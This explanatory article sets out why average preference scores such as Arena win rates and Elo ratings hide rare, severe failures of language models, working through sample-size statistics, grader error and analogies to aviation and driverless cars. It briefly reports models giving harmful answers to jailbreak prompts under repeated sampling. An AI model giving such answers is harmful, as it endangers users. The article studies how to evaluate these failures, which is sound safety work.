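# Average preference scores and rare, severe failures of language models

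## What a preference win rate measures

A preference win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's, averaged over a sample of prompts. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is what the user types. The judge may be a member of the public, a paid contractor or another language model. Developers adopted these scores because much of what people want from an assistant, such as a cover letter, a week's itinerary or a bedtime story, has no single correct answer.

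A preference win rate counts every comparison equally, regardless of how serious the difference between the two responses is. A model may lose many comparisons because it writes slightly duller letters than its rival, but very few because it recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine once in a hundred thousand conversations. The more dangerous of two models can therefore have the higher win rate, so anyone who uses the score as evidence of safety needs to know which comparisons it includes and how they were counted.

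### From one vote to an average

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores out of ten because they thought so many strangers were unlikely to score on the same scale.

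A language model often judges the answers in place of a visitor. The judge's instructions in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) are typical. They tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They don't mention harm, though the wording allows for other factors. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) showed the judge each pair in both orders, across 1,000 prompts.

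A common rule counts a tie as half a win, so the win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the number of comparisons. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) spells out this rule. Under it, a tie between two equally dangerous answers adds the same half point as a tie between two equally good ones, so the win rate does not show a failure that both models share.

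The count is an estimate of an expectation. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the general form, which in simpler notation is

W(A, B) = E[ P(a ≻ b | x) ], with x drawn from D, a from A(x) and b from B(x).

The prompt distribution D consists of the source of the test prompts and how often each kind of prompt comes up in it. For a prompt x drawn from D, model A gives an answer a and model B gives an answer b. Both answers are also random draws, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. P(a ≻ b | x) is the probability that the judge prefers a. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the chance that an annotator picked at random from some population would prefer a, which might be 50% on a contentious question and 80% on a clearer one. The win rate is the average of this probability over all draws of x, a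 and b.

The win rate depends a good deal on the choice of D. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics on Arena and had a model judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. If half the prompts came from each of these two topics, its overall win rate would be 75%. With nine film prompts for every programming prompt, the same answers would give a win rate of about 58%.

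Zhang and Ranganath proved that if a score must rise with the probability of preference and weight every prompt and answer by how often it occurs, it must be a win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probability inside the average. The rescaling can widen the gap between a 60% preference and a 95% one, but it cannot account for severity. If every judge rejects one answer because it is useless and another because it could kill someone, both have a preference probability of zero, so any rescaling gives them the same value. To score them differently, an evaluator needs information about harm from outside the preference data.

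### Elo and Bradley-Terry scores

With two models the win rate is enough. A leaderboard with fifty needs a single number for each, and the usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives every model a strength s and supposes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A win rate W corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(W / (1 − W)) points, so a 55% win rate is a lead of about 35 points. Arena began with Elo and switched to Bradley-Terry, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation.

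Converting win rates to ratings with Bradley-Terry assumes that if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath point out that real preferences need not follow this pattern. For rare harms, though, this assumption matters less than the fact that the ratings rest on the same votes as the win rates, and a vote about a film still counts as much as a vote about a medicine.

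### InstructGPT

The classic use of a win rate is OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that continued text well but followed instructions poorly. Contractors wrote sample answers for it to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for each prompt. The researchers trained a preference model to predict those rankings by applying Bradley-Terry to answers instead of models, so the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a contractor prefers one to the other. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the preference model scored highly.

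The test prompts came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models. The researchers left out customers whose prompts had been used in training, which left 3,196 prompts. The full dataset was at least 96% English, and writing tasks made up nearly half of the prompts that contractors sorted by use. The researchers took no prompts from working products that customers had built with the models, because consent was easier to get on the Playground. For much of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own staff.

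About 40 contractors judged the outputs. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised sensitive content. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each. It instructed them to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Human labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully written examples. Labelers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

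The researchers presented this work as progress in alignment, meaning getting a model to act as its users intend, and they called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Preference ratings were their main metric, with separate tests for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. They concluded that human feedback was "a promising direction for aligning language models with human intent", and that it improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger did. They also wrote that the model was "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and that in most cases it would follow an instruction even where that could do harm. They acknowledged that they had aligned it to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, researchers and customers.

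In the same exercise, the contractors who ranked the outputs also marked whether each one gave harmful advice, encouraged violence or self-harm, or denigrated a protected group. Such outputs were too rare for Ouyang and colleagues to find any statistically significant difference between the models. They had enough prompts to estimate the overall preference to within 3 points, but not enough to determine which model gave harmful advice more often.

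*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how developers train models on preference comparisons and watch user ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, while buyers choose models from leaderboards of human votes.

### Four kinds of rarity, and a fifth problem

A severe failure is an output or action that does far more harm than an ordinary bad answer. "Rare" can mean several things, which require different tests.

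Some failures are rare because the prompts that trigger them are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice every time someone asks about one unusual combination of drugs. Few people in the sample will ask about it. Only 3.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts were requests for advice of any kind, and 0.8% were requests for a moral judgement, so questions on which somebody's health depended must have been even rarer. A tester who suspects this weakness can write a hundred such prompts and find the failure in an afternoon.

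A severe failure can also be a rare answer to a common prompt. For example, thousands of people might ask for help with a spreadsheet, and one might get instructions that wipe the file. A comparison samples only one answer from each model, so it will almost certainly miss the bad one. Testing a wider range of prompts helps little. The tester has to sample many answers to the same prompt, or estimate the probability of the bad answer without waiting for it to appear.

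A third possibility is that an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt harms an unusual user. A strict diet plan may suit most of the people who ask for one but endanger a reader with an eating disorder. The judge in the formula is drawn from a population of annotators and is seldom the person at risk. InstructGPT's contractors could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) similarly criticises aggregate rankings for averaging over users as though they all wanted the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one interaction in 300. A tester can treat such a case as a rare prompt if the user reveals the vulnerability in the conversation. Otherwise, a judge who sees only the text cannot tell whether the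 answer is safe for that user.

Finally, the sample may include no examples of the situation, or almost none. Such a situation is called "out-of-distribution". Arena collects its votes through a chat site, and Chiang and colleagues warned that its prompts might not reflect working products or specialised fields. For example, a model that runs commands on a company's servers can do damage that no visitor to a chat site will ever see. Ten million more votes from the same site would not help, and neither would reweighting the existing ones. Because the votes don't cover the situation, somebody has to think of it and build a test for it.

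A failure can require both a rare prompt and a rare answer to it. If one prompt in a thousand can trigger a failure, and one in a thousand answers to such a prompt shows it, the failure occurs in one conversation in a million.

In all four cases, the evaluation seldom or never shows the harm to someone who would recognise it. The fifth problem doesn't depend on rarity, because the judge sees the behaviour and likes it. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations flagged as moderate or severe more often than to conversations in general. This is not a win rate, because the users weren't comparing two answers, and they may simply like to defer. But if judges in a comparison react the same way, the behaviour raises the score,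 and collecting more votes only increases confidence in the wrong result.

In a milder version, the judge misses an error. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students use a search engine to check a sample of Arena comparisons. The students agreed with the crowd between 73% and 83% of the time and with each other between 79% and 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who had made mistakes or missed factual errors.

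### The case for the average

A win rate describes most users' experience of an assistant better than the obvious alternatives do, because it weights each request by its frequency, and most people make ordinary requests and get ordinary answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public academic tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The collections leaned towards classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically. These tasks made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

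A preference win rate is also cheap to measure, because Arena's visitors supply the prompts and votes for free. About 90,000 visitors had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over three million. The graduate students who checked Arena's votes needed three to five minutes for each comparison.

A preference win rate is also more repeatable than asking people whether an answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. This consistency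 is good for a ranking, but it also means the ranking can hold steady while opinion of every model on it gets worse.

Chiang and colleagues, who built the best-known of these rankings, wrote that their work measured helpfulness but overlooked safety, and that a parallel mechanism was needed to evaluate safety.

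## How averaging hides a rare severe failure, and how many tests would reveal it

Suppose a model beats its rival in 55% of ordinary comparisons, but on 1 prompt in 100,000 it gives an answer that could kill the user. On those prompts, the judge always sees the danger and picks the rival. We can use simple algebra to calculate how much this failure lowers the win rate and how much testing it would take to notice it.

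### One failure in 100,000 prompts

Call the failure rate p. It is the probability that one conversation from the prompt distribution contains the failure, and here each prompt makes a conversation of its own. Let W0 be the win rate on prompts where the model behaves normally, and W1 the win rate where it fails. The overall win rate weights each by how often it comes up:

W = (1 − p)W0 + pW1

The failure therefore lowers the model's average win rate by p(W0 − W1). With p = 0.00001, W0 = 0.55 and W1 = 0, the win rate falls by 0.0000055, or 0.00055 percentage points. The model's 35-point Elo lead shrinks by about 0.004 points.

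Chance moves the score far more than that. A win rate W from n comparisons has a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) of about √(W(1 − W)/n). For 10,000 comparisons this is 0.5 percentage points, some 900 times the drop. A tester who wanted the usual 95% margin, 1.96 standard errors, to be no larger than the drop would need

n = 1.96² × W(1 − W) / (p²(W0 − W1)²)

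comparisons, or about 31 billion, roughly ten thousand times as many as Chatbot Arena had collected by 2025. Even 31 billion is generous, because it assumes that the tester already knows W0 exactly. A conventional significance test would also miss a drop of just 1.96 standard errors about half the time.

Seeing the failure once takes far fewer prompts. The chance that none of n prompts triggers it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 prompts.

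| Failure rate | Comparisons needed to shrink the 95% margin to the size of the drop | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 310 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 billion | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.1 trillion | 3 million |

The number of comparisons needed to detect a failure from the win rate grows as 1/p², where p is the failure's frequency. A failure that is ten times rarer lowers the win rate by a tenth as much, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the tester needs a hundred times as many comparisons. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 comparisons, nearly all of the noise comes from the other 99,999, where judges choose between two cover letters or two itineraries.

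When someone reads the answers looking for the failure, the cover letters add no noise, and a single lethal answer proves that the failure exists. A failure with probability p per prompt turns up after 1/p prompts on average, so one that is ten times rarer takes only ten times as many prompts to find.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on how the rival behaves. If the rival had the same fault, the two dangerous answers would tie, W1 would be 0.5 and the drop would be eleven times smaller. The tester would then need 3.8 trillion comparisons, while a reader who could recognise the failure would still need only about 300,000 prompts.

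### Votes without margins

Even after 31 billion comparisons, the tester would know only that the model loses very slightly more often than it should. The cause could just as well be clumsy limericks on 1 prompt in 100,000, because votes are ordinal data and record only which answer won, not by how much. Cardinal data, such as a harm rating from 0 to 1,000, would distinguish a lethal answer from a clumsy one.

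In principle, repeated votes can reveal some of the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wider gap in strength between two answers makes the vote more lopsided, but this effect soon becomes tiny. An answer 15 units weaker than its rival wins about three times in ten million, so telling it apart from an answer 25 units weaker would take around ten million votes on the same pair.

In practice the votes come from many people with different needs, and pooling them loses more information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is not an input to the preference model, such as who the person is. Its example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid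 programme for low-income students, but a few need the grant to afford college. Suppose a paragraph about the grant reduces the chatbot's benefit by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and increases it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Including the paragraph raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per user, but users would vote against it by four to one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard preference model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another one picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs, and a model flexible enough to give every answer any score. They also showed that, for each person, the Borda count replaces an answer's value with its percentile among the answers on offer, which discards how strongly the person feels about it. The worst answer on offer gets the bottom percentile whether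 it would kill someone or is merely dull.

The Borda count often agrees with the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so when hidden context adds the same random spread to the value of every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. That condition seems to fit ordinary differences in taste, but it fits poorly when an answer suits most people and is disastrous for a few, because the value of that answer varies much more from person to person than the value of the alternatives.

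It has been proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Ordinary least-squares regression on numerical ratings does recover that ranking.

They also tested the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained preference models on each half and on both together, without labels in the combined data to show which criterion the raters had used. They then used each model to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

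Another version of the combined model predicted a range of scores for each answer. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. When they ranked answers by the same model's average prediction, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the standard model's, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range. The researchers tested only how the model scored existing answers, so the result is indirect evidence about an assistant trained on those scores.

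How much can pooled votes lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out a worst case. In their model each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every answer and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry curve. A number β sets how reliably users vote for what is better for them. At β = 10, a user who gets everything from one answer and nothing from the other picks correctly 99.995% of the time. Distortion is the best average benefit that any choice could deliver, divided by the average benefit of the choice that the votes lead to. If each user votes once, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

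(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with infinitely many votes. At β = 10 this is about 5. The Borda count does worse: its guarantee is at best about β when β is large, though it can't exceed the square of the expression above.

The proof uses a small minority of users with a lot at stake. Suppose that 4.8% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the other answers. At β = 10, every answer, including a, wins half its votes against each of the others. But the average benefit of a is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of the others. The votes don't reflect this difference, so a voting rule can do no better than pick at random, and with many answers it will nearly always pick the wrong one.

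The bound gets much worse when the scale includes severe harm. If the bottom of the scale represents a fatal answer, the difference between two ordinary answers might be only a thousandth of the scale. If users still pick the better of the two 73% of the time, β is about 1,000, and the unavoidable worst case rises to about 500.

This limit is the worst case across all conceivable populations of users, and real populations may be far from it. Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, where the top model could in theory deliver about β times less average benefit than another model on the list. If the site pairs models in certain uneven ways, the gap has no limit, and the site already shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. These results are a reason to check the ranking against other measures, but they don't establish how far off it is.

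### When an average is enough

A defender of averages can reply that the problem is which quantity people average. Expected loss is also an average, with each outcome's severity weighted by its probability, and insurers and engineers use it to compare rare disasters with common nuisances. Suppose that 10% of a model's ordinary answers are bad, with a severity of 1 each, and that the severe failure has a severity of 1,000,000. The bad answers then add 0.1 to the expected loss per prompt. The severe failure, with a probability of 0.00001 per prompt, adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10, which is 100 times as much.

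The reply is correct if the severity scale is sound and the sample is large enough. With 10,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance of seeing no severe failure, in which case the measured loss will be about 0.1. If one appears, the measured loss jumps to about 100. For a standard error of around 10%, the tester needs to see about 100 severe failures, which takes 10 million prompts. The number is large, but it grows as 1/p and is far below 31 billion. Stratified sampling, which tests risky kinds of prompt more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling, can reduce it.

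The severity scale is harder to settle. If the same failure were weighted at a thousand instead of a million, it would contribute only 0.01, a tenth as much as the ordinary bad answers. Data on which answers people prefer can't show which weight is right. Letting the people with the strongest feelings decide is also risky, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A developer who wants a severity-weighted score has to choose the weights and defend them.

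### What a clean test run proves

Testers often finish a run without seeing any failure. To find out what that rules out, set the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p and ln(0.05) to −3, so the number of clean tests needed is n ≈ 3/p. By this rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, n clean tests rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300,000 clean tests, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The 95% means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300,000 tests less than one time in twenty, not that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

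A failure rate just under 1 in 100,000 could mean nearly 10,000 failures a day for an assistant that handles a billion messages a day. Most safety tests use far fewer than 300,000 prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand tests with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion messages. To rule out more than one expected failure a day, a tester would need three billion tests with no failures.

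Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the same difficulty as a probability. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The same formula applies to numbers of prompts. After 300,000 tests without a failure, such an observer should give even odds that the first failure will come within the next 300,000 messages, which take 26 seconds to arrive at a billion messages a day.

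Someone who already has good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence comes from that earlier reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a program for a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed that before testing.

The expected number of failures is also easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. At a million messages a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number is one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%, because some days bring two or three failures and 37% bring none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures in a footnote and approximates the chance as 1. Multiplying the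 number of messages by the failure rate approximates the chance well only when the product is well below 1. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure reaches 99.9%.

Real prompts differ in how dangerous they are, and Jones and colleagues allow for this. Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. The chance that n prompts produce at least one failure is then

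1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A few prompts that are highly likely to elicit a failure can account for most of the total risk. If the test set misses them, finding no failures is only weak evidence that the model will be safe in deployment. Jones and colleagues try to estimate the deployment risk by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts they tested.

### Mistakes by the grader

All of this assumes that someone recognises the failure whenever it appears. With 300,000 transcripts to check for the failure, the grader will usually be another language model, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it will raise about 300 false alarms. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, there will be only about 3 true cases. Even if the grader catches all of them, only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct, and a tester who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate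 the failure rate about a hundredfold.

People can check the 303 flagged transcripts. At five minutes each, this would take about 25 hours, a small job for a company about to release a model. Missed failures are harder to find, because someone would have to reread the transcripts that the grader passed. If the grader catches 80% of true failures, a 95% chance of detecting at least one requires about 375,000 prompts instead of 300,000. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, adding prompts will not reveal it.

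False alarms matter even more when a tester samples the same prompt many times, but repeated sampling can also reveal many failures that a single answer would miss. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

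Another language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless. For 82% of the requests, it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers. If its errors were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged about ten harmless answers per request, and nearly every request would have seemed to produce a failure. So a model can grade accurately enough to find rare failures, at least when most of the answers are refusals, which are easy to recognise. A wrong dose in a page of fluent medical advice is probably harder to spot.

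### Dependent tests and new versions

The rule of three also requires independent tests. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 prompts and has a language model rephrase each one in 100 ways. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 300,000 tests give no more information than 3,000 would, and a run with no failures cannot rule out failure rates below 1 in 1,000. Usually the dependence is weaker. If the correlation within each group of 100 is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 27,500 independent tests, enough to rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 9,000 if none fail.

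Failures can also cluster in deployment. If one bad instruction to an assistant always produces 100 failures at once, a million messages with one expected failure have only about a 1% chance of containing any. A week without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if failures occurred independently, even though the expected number is the same.

The limit applies only to the version of the model that the tester ran. Littlewood and Strigini argued that fixing a fault in critical software may introduce another, and that the old test record doesn't limit how bad the new fault could be. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on prompts unrelated to the fault, so the case for restarting the count of tests is at least as strong. A developer who claims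 that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged would need evidence, and a stable win rate can't provide it, for the reasons given above.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this testing problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a computer system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

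Aviation rules allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This target was reasonable, because an aircraft has many systems that must meet it, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated that just one system at the limit would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Finding and fixing faults one at a time is too slow to reach the required reliability either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed the bugs from six programs one by one. They estimated that one program would need 23 fixes, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common bugs early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

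Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show that the failures were independent without testing for as long as before. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

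A developer who puts a filter behind a language model could make the same mistake by multiplying two failure rates of 1 in 1,000 to get 1 in a million. If the filter fails on the same odd prompts as the model, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Driverless cars are a closer parallel, because the public uses them in huge numbers and most trips are uneventful. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the death rate for human drivers in America at 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to do this. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take 225 years, because it requires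 measuring a small difference between two low rates. The source of these figures, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Kalra also pointed out that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test. Something like this has since happened. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. At the national rate for human drivers, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, which is still too few to compare deaths precisely.

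Less serious crashes can be compared after far fewer miles. When the RAND report came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) replied on a mailing list that a million miles would be enough to compare crashes of all kinds, and that seat belts and airbags would go on preventing deaths whoever was driving. Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and in crashes that set off an airbag after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 30% chance of having none.

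Bishop's argument works because a fatal crash is usually a worse version of an ordinary one. Nobody has established a similar relation between minor and severe failures in language models. A model that writes fewer clumsy letters may be no less likely to recommend a fatal dose, so counting common faults can't replace searching for rare, severe ones.

Language models are much easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of prompts at the same time, while a car has to drive every mile. Butler and Finelli noted a similar exception to their own argument. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester can expect to reach the target in 1.3 years instead of a million. They added that somebody must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is especially true of written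 answers, because bad medical advice may not be as obvious as a crash.

The larger scale of use offsets some of that advantage. A thousand aircraft flying continuously for 30 years would log about 260 million hours. An assistant that receives a billion messages a day handles that many messages in a little over six hours.

Aircraft designers also have other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers keep designs simple and change a trusted design only a little at a time, but found that even these habits gave less assurance for software than for mechanical parts. Either habit is hard to apply to a model with billions of parameters that its developer replaces every few months.

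People who want a harmful answer look for prompts that produce it and share them. A kind of prompt that made up 1 in 100,000 of the test sample can then become far more common in real use, and the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate no longer holds.

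## Which prompts the score is averaged over

A win rate or a failure rate applies only to the mix of prompts it was measured on. Evaluators take prompts from public arenas, published logs of chatbot conversations, fixed sets that researchers write or select, and the private traffic of companies that run assistants. The mixes differ widely. For example, programming accounts for about a quarter of the prompts in one source and 4% of the messages in another. Few published breakdowns show how often people ask for medical or legal help or write in a crisis.

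### Prompts from arena visitors

*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, later Arena), sorts the prompts that visitors typed between late May and late July 2025 into seven overlapping categories. Coding made up 25.8% of the prompts, creative writing 11.7% and mathematics 6.9%. The other four categories describe a prompt's form or difficulty; for example, 17.8% of prompts belonged to conversations with more than one turn. Slightly over half the prompts were in English. No category covers medicine, law, crises or work with tools, so the table gives no share for them.

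*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) grouped Arena prompts by subject and found that about 30% were about programming and software. In the earlier *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang grouped about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024, and the three largest groups were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and maths. Such figures depend partly on the grouping software. On a sample of 10,000 prompts, one program grouped questions about AI with programming, while another put them in a separate group.

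Many people visit an arena to try out models, which affects the prompts they write. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena run by the French government, warns that visitors may send short, simplified prompts to test a model instead of giving it a real task. The arena's participants also tend to be already interested in AI. On LMArena, *Who Defines "Best"?* found that different users repeatedly submitted the same test questions. It also found that when two answers barely differed, visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time. Someone in serious distress probably has little reason to visit a site that asks them to vote between two answers.

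Users from many countries can still ask about a narrow range of subjects. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries on models that search the web, and its largest topics were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%).

The choice of prompts can change which model ranks higher. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On the hardest prompts from expert users, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. By the Elo formula, Opus would beat Grok in about 49% of comparisons on general prompts and 65% on the expert ones.

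An arena can also cover only one field, as in Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), where physicians judged 11 models. This gives medicine a separate score, but doctors' prompts don't represent patients' prompts well. Scale Labs rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about their own field as highly difficult, and found that professionals and the public ask different questions about health.

### Published conversation logs

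The best-known public log is WildChat, a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected, with consent, from people they gave free access to ChatGPT. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and most of the answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

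The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the users knew more about technology than most people do. It also cites evidence that heavy users dominate the log. Users had to agree to share their transcripts and IP addresses, as *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes. This gave people with private questions good reason to go elsewhere, although some users revealed sensitive information anyway.

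Automated or repetitive use can distort a public log too. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which users asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations has such large spikes in daily traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024.

Another large log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), came from a site where people could compare 25 models. The paper sorts prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters, including five about coding and software and three about unsafe topics. It warns that this mix might not match real use. It also drops prompts shorter than 32 characters before sorting, so a message such as "I took too many pills" would not count towards any topic.

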